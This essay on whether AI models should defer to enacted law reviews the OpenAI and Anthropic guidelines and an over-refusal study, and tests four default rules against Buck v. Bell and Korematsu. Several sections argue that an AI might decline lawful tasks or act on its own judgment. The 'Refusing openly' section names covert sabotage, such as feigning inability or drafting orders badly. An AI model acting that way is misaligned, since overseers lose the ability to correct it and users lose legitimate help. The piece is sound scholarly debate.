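OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* at least twice since October 2025. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under eighteen. The August 18, 2026 revision covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant, questions that rest on false premises, and how models describe their own abilities. OpenAI did not mention a change to the rules on obeying the law in either announcement. It has also cautioned that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the document.

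Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to the model's own judgment. The first version, from 2023, took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues point out that the January 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts. In it, Anthropic lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many considerations for Claude to weigh, and expects Claude to follow relevant laws as a good professional would. But Anthropic also describes human conscience as a backstop in case the law permits something morally catastrophic, or deteriorates until it does, and wants Claude's work to have the same backstop.

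The constitution places special emphasis on Claude refusing to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can hold the people involved to account, and whether those people are acting openly. DeWitt's orders would have passed much of this test in 1942. An elected president and Congress had authorized them, the army published them, and the courts were open. The army did conceal how weak its reasons were, but Claude could not have known that, so it would have had to rely on conscience as a backstop to refuse.

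Under this document, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline to take part, but Anthropic does not want it to express disagreement through deception, sabotage, or resistance to correction. This limits the damage if Claude's conscience is mistaken. A model that wrongly thought a vaccination law was monstrous could refuse to help administer it, but officials could still find someone else to do the work.

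Both approaches require trusting someone's moral judgment. OpenAI relies more on the people who write its rules, which makes its models easier to predict and correct. Anthropic relies more on the model, which could respond to a wrong that nobody anticipated but could also act on a mistaken belief that something is wrong.

### The blind refusal study

Most people who ask a model about an unjust rule want help getting around it. Earlier tests of excessive refusal used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. Pattison, with Lorenzo Manuali and Seth Lazar, instead used requests that did involve breaking a rule and tested whether models could tell which rules deserved obedience.

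They distinguished several reasons a rule might not deserve compliance. The body that made it may have had no right to make it. The rule itself may be bad, for example because it is arbitrary or spreads burdens unfairly. Officials may apply a good rule unfairly, perhaps retroactively or only to some people. Or the rule may be sound and fairly applied, but the user may have a compelling reason for an exception. For comparison, they included rules to which none of these problems applied. They combined these categories with nineteen kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords.

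Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each asked for help doing what a rule forbade, since a request for help with a complaint would not have tested whether models help people break rules. Automated checks removed implausible cases and cases where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse.

The researchers gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 then classified the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if it gave advice the user could act on. "Refusal" therefore includes long, sympathetic answers that suggest consulting a lawyer or filing a complaint, which some users might find useful.

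| | Defective rules | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models helped, all requests | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Models helped, no dangerous knowledge needed | 40.4% | about 7% |
| Grok-4 helped | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Answer examined whether the rule deserved compliance | 57.5% | 4.5% |

Models were about six times as likely to help with a request about a defective rule as with one about a sound rule, so their refusals depended partly on whether the rule was defective. But they still refused three-quarters of the requests that Pattison thinks they should have granted. Among those requests, they helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user had a good reason for an exception to a sound rule (22.7%). The refusal rate was high partly because 57.4% of the requests about defective rules called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as knowledge of computer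 security. When the requests needed no such knowledge, models still refused 59.6% of the time.

The models differed widely. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests about defective rules, and letting the main model reason before it answered made almost no difference. Grok-4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade rules that deserved obedience. Pattison concludes that Grok-4 was more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of rules apart.

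That conclusion depends somewhat on the measure. The gap between Grok-4's two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the overall gap of 20.4. But most rules that people want to evade are probably sound, so a high rate of helping people evade sound rules matters a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier model of judicial errors, that 5 requests in 100 concern an unjust rule. At the overall rates, models would help with about 1.2 of those 5 and with 4 of the other 95, so nearly a quarter of the requests they helped with would concern an unjust rule. Grok-4 would help with 2.9 of the 5 and about 32 of the 95, so the share would be only one in twelve.

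The models often refused to help with a defective rule even when they noticed what was wrong with it. They considered whether the rule deserved compliance in 56.5% of all refusals. The published figures imply that they also did so in about 61% of the answers that helped, so noticing the defect made little difference to whether a model helped. In Pattison's view, the models can reason about unjust rules but do not act on that reasoning.

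The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on refusal. Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's classifications. They agreed closely with it on whether an answer helped, but much less on whether the answer examined the rule's defect, which GPT-5.4 consistently reported more often than they did. The true figure is therefore probably below 57.5%.

The study also does not establish that models defer to law in particular. Only 256 of the 1,290 requests, about a fifth, concerned rules made by governments. The rest concerned rules made by employers, landlords, schools, online platforms and similar bodies, which have no democratic mandate. A model's refusal to help someone evade a housing association's rule is more likely to be a response to rule-breaking in general than deference to an elected legislature. Safety training could produce that response even if no developer chose enacted law as a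 default.

For government rules, a law-following AI might have to refuse for a better reason, which is that helping someone commit a crime is often a crime too. In May 1942, federal law treated anyone who aided a federal offence as guilty of it, so an agent that told Fred Korematsu how to stay in San Leandro unnoticed could have been acting illegally by the standards that apply to a human. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' distinction between what an agent does and what it thinks of the law, the agent could have told him the order was wrong, but probably not how to evade it.

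Pattison tested models from early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. A more lasting limit is that the study used only obvious injustices. One of its automated checks rejected any case in which a politically moderate, impartial observer would not immediately agree that the rule was unjust. Refusing to help in the cases that remained is hard to defend, but the check also excluded disputed rules, where a model's judgment is most likely to go wrong. Moderate observers applying the check in Virginia in 1924 would probably have excluded the sterilization Act as too debatable.

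## Four default rules for AI, applied to the historical cases

### How far an AI resembles a judge

Much of the case for an AI that defaults to enacted law comes from the case for judicial deference. But an AI's position differs from a judge's, and only some of the differences favour deference.

When the Supreme Court holds a statute unconstitutional, the statute usually can no longer be enforced, which is why Thayer wanted judges to be cautious. An AI cannot override a legislature in this way. If an AI had told John Bell in October 1927 that it would not draw up the papers for Carrie Buck's operation, Virginia's Act would have remained in force and a clerk could have typed the papers instead. Thayer's main argument therefore applies only weakly to a single refusal.

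It has more force when one model does the paperwork in every hospital and county office in a state. If the developer trained the model to refuse, the statute might become unworkable, and voters could not remove the developer. Judges also hear both sides and publish their reasons, which lawyers can challenge. An AI usually hears from one user, who may be lying, and it cannot summon a witness. Its answers depend on principles that companies often choose out of public view, as Kolt and colleagues complain. An AI should therefore be more hesitant than a judge to call a law unjust because of facts it cannot check.

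An AI's mistakes may be easier to correct than a court's. A developer can retrain a model, whereas the Supreme Court has not overruled *Buck* in almost a century. But a government that dislikes a justified refusal can also press the developer to retrain the model, and it can't put the same pressure on a judge with life tenure.

The best reason to doubt the analogy between judges and AI agents is that agents help carry out decisions. Holmes declined to stop Dr. Bell from operating on Carrie Buck. An agent that drafts the order and books the operating room is helping with the operation, so its position is closer to that of Bell's staff. Someone can reasonably think that judges should leave a question to legislators and still refuse to assist the surgeon. Justice Jackson drew a similar line in *Korematsu*, where he would neither interfere with the army nor uphold a conviction for disobeying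 its order.

Judicial deference also does not justify an AI basing its moral opinions on enacted law. A judge who defers to the legislature is not ruling that the law is right, and Thayer wanted voters to hold their legislators responsible for harmful laws. If an AI told voters that a law is right because it is the law, they would have less reason to do so.

### Four rules and four warning signs

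The comparison that follows is the author's own, and no developer has adopted these rules in this form. Each is a possible policy for an AI that has to deal with a law in force:

- Under a full default, the law settles both what the AI calls right and what it does.
- Under an acts-only default, the law limits what the AI does. If someone asks whether a law is right, the AI sets out the main arguments and does not choose between them.
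- Under a guarded default, the AI presumes that a law is right and helps carry it out unless enough warning signs appear. If they do, it examines the law's justification for itself. Until someone answers its concerns, it openly declines to help enforce the law, and it gives the people affected any lawful help they ask for.
- Under own judgment, the AI answers and acts on its own view of what is right.

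The acts-only default resembles the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, except that they would allow a developer to add moral limits.

The guarded default needs a list of signs. Four features of *Buck* and *Korematsu* suggest themselves:

- The law causes irreversible bodily harm, or it confines people.
- Its targets have little or no political voice.
- The facts that justify it come only from someone with an interest in the outcome.
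- The people it affects get no real hearing on their own cases.

The usual reasons for trusting a law are weak when any of these signs is present. Repealing a law does not undo a sterilization. One speaker in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue about eugenics, would ban even paid, voluntary sterilization, partly because the decision is irreversible and poverty makes people desperate. People without votes cannot use the remedy Thayer relied on. An interested party may leave out whatever hurts its case, and without a hearing nobody is likely to notice.

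### Virginia in 1927

Suppose an AI with the general knowledge of its time is available in Virginia in the summer of 1927, after the Supreme Court has upheld the sterilization Act. A voter asks whether the Act is right. Bell asks for help preparing an order to sterilize another patient at the Colony. The patient asks for help contesting it.

| Rule | Is this law right? | Prepare the order | Help me contest it |
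|---|---|---|---|
| Full default | Yes, because it is the law | Prepares it | Helps with the appeals the law provides |
| Acts-only default | Sets out the arguments | Prepares it if it is lawful | Helps by any lawful means |
| Guarded default | Explains why it no longer presumes so | Declines | Helps by any lawful means |
| Own judgment | Depends on the AI's beliefs | Depends on the AI's beliefs | Depends on the AI's beliefs |

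An AI following the acts-only default would give the voter a far better answer than one following the full default, because it could report Laughlin's theory, the Catholic objections, Punnett's arithmetic, and the state courts that had struck down similar laws. But most scientists who doubted the theory had kept quiet, so an accurate summary of published opinion in 1927 would still have made the Act look well supported. The AI would also prepare Bell's order, because the Supreme Court had ruled it lawful.

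The rules differ least on the patient's request. *Buck* upheld the statute, but the Colony had to show that each patient met its criteria, and the Act allowed an appeal to the circuit court. Even an AI on the full default could help with that appeal without breaking its rule. It could point out that the Act required a patient to be the "probable" parent of children with the same affliction, and that Priddy's own figures did not make this probable under the simple one-gene theory. It could collect school reports and suggest expert witnesses. Frank Osborn had won in New York with evidence of this kind. For someone in Carrie Buck's position in 1924, having a competent and loyal assistant might have mattered more than which of these rules it followed.

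Even a diligent assistant would not have protected every patient. A patient whose family did show a hereditary condition would probably have lost her appeal, and an AI following the acts-only default would then have prepared the order for her operation.

### California in 1942

Suppose it is early May 1942, and DeWitt has just ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry out of Fred Korematsu's district. A resident asks an AI whether the order is right, an army officer asks it for help drafting the order for the next district, and Korematsu asks it for help contesting his.

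An AI following the acts-only default must first predict how the courts will rule on the order the officer wants. The president and Congress both backed such orders, so the AI would probably expect the courts to uphold them, and it would draft the next one. An AI following the guarded default would decline because all four signs were present. It could instead offer to draft a plan for individual hearings, modeled on Britain's.

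Korematsu could have gotten help with a lawsuit under any of these rules, unless an AI using its own judgment sided with the army. But a lawsuit would have been slow. Mitsuye Endo's took more than two years, and in May Korematsu needed a way to stay at home.

The guarded default as defined here would not let an AI help Korematsu hide, because it permits only lawful help, and aiding a federal offence was itself an offence. Under this default, an AI need not help enforce a suspect law, but it must still obey the criminal law. An AI using its own judgment might have helped him hide, which would have been the better outcome in this case. That is a real argument for independent judgment, but the same AI might help anyone it sympathized with to break any law it disliked.

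### Vaccination and a minimum wage

It is more useful to test the signs on laws that most people would defend than on *Buck* and *Korematsu*, which they were chosen to fit. Two laws that the Supreme Court considered serve as controls: the Cambridge vaccination order that Jacobson disobeyed in 1902, and the minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., that the Court struck down in *Adkins*.

| Sign | Sterilization, Virginia | Exclusion, California | Vaccination, Cambridge | Minimum wage, Washington |
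|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible bodily harm, or confinement | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Targets lack a political voice | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Facts only from an interested party | Almost entirely | Yes | No | No |
| No real individual hearing | Yes, despite the formal one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The vaccination order applied to voters and non-voters alike, and the evidence for vaccination came from doctors in many countries who had no stake in Cambridge. But Jacobson got no real hearing on his own case, because the trial judge excluded all his evidence about earlier reactions. His risk of bodily harm may also have been more serious than usual. If so, two signs were present for him and only one for his neighbours, which suggests that he should have had a medical exemption and that the order was otherwise sound.

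The minimum wage law does surprisingly badly. Congress passed it in 1918, when residents of Washington could not vote for Congress and women in most of the country could not vote at all. Willie Lyons, the lift operator who lost her job, also had no individual hearing, but that is a weak objection to the law. Legislatures pass general rules without hearing everyone affected, and this one did not depend on any claim about Lyons. The lack of a hearing is a serious warning only when a law rests on a claim about a particular person, such as that her children will inherit a condition or that he may be a saboteur.

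If one sign were enough to end the presumption, an AI following the guarded default would have to stop presuming that the minimum wage was right. Requiring three signs keeps the presumption in both control cases and still ends it for sterilization and exclusion.

That threshold still produces false alarms. A health officer who detains a ship's foreign passengers because one of them has plague is confining people who can't vote, on the officer's own word, before any hearing. All four signs are arguably present, yet most people would still want the AI to help. The guarded default needs an exception for urgent measures, limited to the time it takes to test each person or hold a hearing. That exception would have excused some temporary restrictions in February 1942, but not years in a camp.

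The signs also miss serious wrongs, such as the Racial Integrity Act, Virginia's 1924 ban on interracial marriage. Black Virginians had little political voice, which is one of the signs. But the ban caused no irreversible bodily harm and confined only those who broke it. Its supporters defended it mainly as a moral and racial principle, so a hearing on the facts would have changed little. An AI following the guarded default with a threshold of three signs would therefore have presumed the ban right.

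### What people could see at the time

Anyone who writes such a list today already knows how *Buck* and *Korematsu* turned out. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, an essay on language models trained on historical text, calls this the "curse of knowledge", as when a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed. The four signs are useful only if someone without that knowledge could have noticed them.

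In Virginia, most of the evidence was available. Anyone could learn that the operation was permanent and that many of its likely targets could not vote under the state constitution. The trial record showed where Laughlin got his facts, and that Buck's lawyer called no witnesses and had served on the Colony's board. It did not show that he later met the other side to discuss the appeal. Someone who read the record carefully in 1927 could have doubted that the hearing was real, though Holmes's opinion alone would have reassured them.

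California is an easier case. In May 1942 the documents that later discredited DeWitt's claims were secret or did not yet exist, but it was public knowledge that the army was sending citizens to guarded camps without hearings and that their immigrant parents could not become citizens. Some evidence about motive was public too. The California growers' official whom Justice Murphy later quoted had admitted that his members had selfish reasons for wanting Japanese Americans removed. His admission appeared in the *Saturday Evening Post* of May 9, 1942, the last day Korematsu could lawfully remain at home.

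It is harder to show that anyone in 1927 would have chosen these signs. Three of them had some support in earlier rulings. Judges in several states had objected to the lack of adequate process, Judge McPherson had condemned the operation itself, and Judge Rudd had refused to take the New York board's science on trust. Political voice became a prominent concern only with Justice Stone's footnote in 1938, eleven years after *Buck* but four years before DeWitt's orders. A designer in 1927 who used only the three older signs would have found all of them in Buck's case, just enough to meet a threshold of three.

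Someone also has to apply the signs, and people in the 1920s might have applied them badly. Beier, the superintendent of Wisconsin's institution for the "feeble-minded", gave an undated talk, *The Operation of the Wisconsin Sterilization Law*, that traced the "science of eugenics" to the rediscovery of Mendel's laws. Many listeners would have considered him an expert rather than an interested party, and they would have seen Priddy the same way. Doubts did reach a popular audience eventually. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Tomorrow's Children (1934)* describes a film, released seven years after the ruling, in which a judge quotes Holmes and a group of doctors ask who has the right to decide who may have children.

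The signs would be more reliable if an AI could check them without judging anyone's character or the science. It could ask whether the targets are allowed to vote, whether anyone testified for them, and whether the official who supplied the facts also runs the programme. In Virginia, even a convinced eugenicist would have answered no to the first two questions and yes to the third.

### What a model trained before 1931 would believe

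Independent judgment looks best when we imagine an AI with modern beliefs. An AI built in 1927 would have learned from the books, newspapers and journals of its time. Researchers can now partly test what such an AI would have believed, because several groups have trained language models only on old text.

The best known is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared its answers to moral questions with those of GPT-5.5. They rewrote twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys as unfinished sentences. Each model completed each sentence 25 times, giving a one-word verdict and then a reason. The researchers usually took the majority verdict as the model's position.

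The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics, which included contraception, capital punishment, and married women's paid work. On marriage between people of different races, talkie chose the answer "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." An AI that acted on this view would have helped enforce Virginia's Racial Integrity Act and seen nothing wrong with doing so.

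Other evidence is similar but more anecdotal. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) includes a screenshot in which talkie answers that it would not let a Black professor teach its child. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic analysis and invented contradictory statistics. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced only a birth notice, so the prejudice did not appear in everything the models wrote.

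None of the twelve topics was eugenics, and nobody appears to have published a period-trained model's answer on it. So the claim that such a model would have endorsed Virginia's Act is an inference from its answers on other topics. The inference is plausible, but talkie would be a poor way to test it. When Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was about 1860, decades before the first sterilization law. *Chronologic* (2026) also finds that talkie is only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

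Talkie also picked up some later information. Levine and colleagues report that it can give some details of the Second World War, and they used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to exclude modern text, but their model's cutoff comes before most of the sterilization cases. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Versions with cutoffs before and after 1927 would suit the question better. Telling a modern model to pretend it is from the period is a poor substitute, since *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that even a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern one.

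Polay and colleagues object that such models reflect the views of the narrow group who got into print, mostly white, male and elite. This is a serious fault in historical research, but it is part of what makes the models useful for testing independent judgment, because a developer in 1927 would have used the same printed sources. The patients of the Virginia Colony published very little, but some dissent did appear in print. Talkie's training text includes case law, and most courts that reviewed sterilization laws before 1927 had struck them down. An AI trained on those opinions would have learned that the laws were legally doubtful and that many of the judges admired their purpose.

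The objection is that today's models may share some mistake that most educated people now make, even though they have much better views on race and disability than educated Americans had in 1927, when the Supreme Court decided *Buck*. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI systems will reinforce current values and so prolong practices that later generations will condemn. *Token and Taboo* adds that developers train models to be harmless by current standards, which may make them worse at questioning a moral taboo.

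Qiu and colleagues propose training AI systems to learn from how morals have changed over the centuries. That might help with a slow trend such as the decline of slavery. But in the 1920s many people saw eugenics as progress, and fifteen states had passed sterilization laws in fifteen years. An AI that extrapolated from that trend would have been more confident in the mistaken view that eugenics was progress.

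Defaulting to law has the same problem, because the educated opinion that an AI would have absorbed in 1927 had also persuaded Virginia's legislators. Enacted law and independent judgment would probably both have failed. The warning signs are somewhat more reliable because an AI can notice that a patient had no effective lawyer even if it believes everything Laughlin wrote.

### When every AI makes the same mistake

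People who doubt one judge or doctor can often go to another. The judges who ruled on the nine early sterilization laws read one another's opinions, so their rulings were not fully independent, but the courts still split seven to two. If one AI had advised all nine courts and they had followed it, they would all have ruled the same way, which could have been better than what happened or much worse.

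Research on forecasting gives an idea of how much disagreement copies of a model lose. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *N* forecasters are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 70.2% that a single copy managed alone. Adding more copies barely helps. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a million copies would still be worth fewer than 1.5 forecasters.

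Using models from different companies adds only limited independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the answers may have been in some models' training data, which could distort these figures. Suggested causes of the correlation include similar designs, similar training from human feedback, and overlapping data. Levine and colleagues similarly note that today's models all learned, directly or indirectly, from the web.

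These studies examine predictions, which turn out right or wrong, and moral errors might be more or less alike than errors in prediction. But a shared error does harm whatever the subject. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that a common scoring system can look best to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off, partly because the same people may be turned away everywhere. A patient in 1927 whom one doctor labelled "feeble-minded" could hope that another would disagree. If both doctors had relied on the same model, the second opinion would mostly have repeated the first.

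In 1927 an AI that followed local law would have helped sterilize people in Virginia but not in New York, which had repealed its statute. An AI that followed its own judgment would have given the same answer in both states. This difference is an argument for a default to enacted law, at least on questions that states decide separately. The argument does not apply to a national measure such as the removal of Japanese Americans, where every AI that deferred would have deferred to the same orders.

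Under the guarded default, if every model used the same four signs, they would all miss the Racial Integrity Act. Developers could reduce that risk by choosing different signs and thresholds, but people would then find it harder to predict what a given AI would do.

### Refusing openly

Under the guarded default, an AI that will not prepare an order says so and gives its reasons. It doesn't pretend it can't do the work, deliberately lose the file, or draft the order badly in the hope that a court will reject it. Anthropic asks roughly this of Claude when it describes Claude as a conscientious objector. Open refusal falls between doing whatever the law permits and actively obstructing the law.

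The main advantage of open refusal is that people can still correct the AI. If a model had wrongly refused to send out vaccination notices during the Cambridge smallpox outbreak, health officials would have known at once and could have given the work to a clerk. If it had secretly delayed the notices, people might have died before anyone noticed. An open refusal can also alert people to a problem. If an AI had told Bell's office that the patient's lawyer had called no witnesses, someone would have had to answer the point or knowingly ignore it.

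In Pattison's tests, models mostly refused people who wanted to evade unjust rules. An AI that turned Korematsu away but drafted DeWitt's orders would be refusing the wrong person. The guarded default would turn DeWitt away rather than Korematsu, although it still would not help Korematsu hide.

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure, and its severity varies enormously. By the figures Priddy gave at trial, a year's delay for the 75 to 100 women in a position like Carrie Buck's would have cost Virginia between $15,000 and $20,000 and kept the women confined for another year. The added confinement is serious, but the state imposed it and could have avoided it by releasing them. During an epidemic, a delay of a few weeks can be fatal, so an AI should need stronger evidence before refusing.

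Open refusal might also accomplish very little. In 1942 the army had soldiers and typists who could have done the work a model refused, and Bell had a staff. An official who expects a model to object can use a different one, or pressure its developer to change it. FASPE, an organization that teaches professional ethics through the history of Nazi Germany, describes how complicit professionals reshaped their ethical ideas until forced sterilization seemed to serve the nation's "health". Retraining could reshape a model's ethical ideas in the same way, and much faster.

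If officials did depend on one model, its refusal would amount to a veto that nobody had voted for. A developer could limit this by sending refusals to a named official or a court, which could order someone else to do the work and would have to give a reason. But this procedure would require a law, and a legislature as nearly unanimous as Virginia's in 1924 might not pass one. It could instead make the refusal illegal, leaving the AI to choose between breaking the law and preparing the order.
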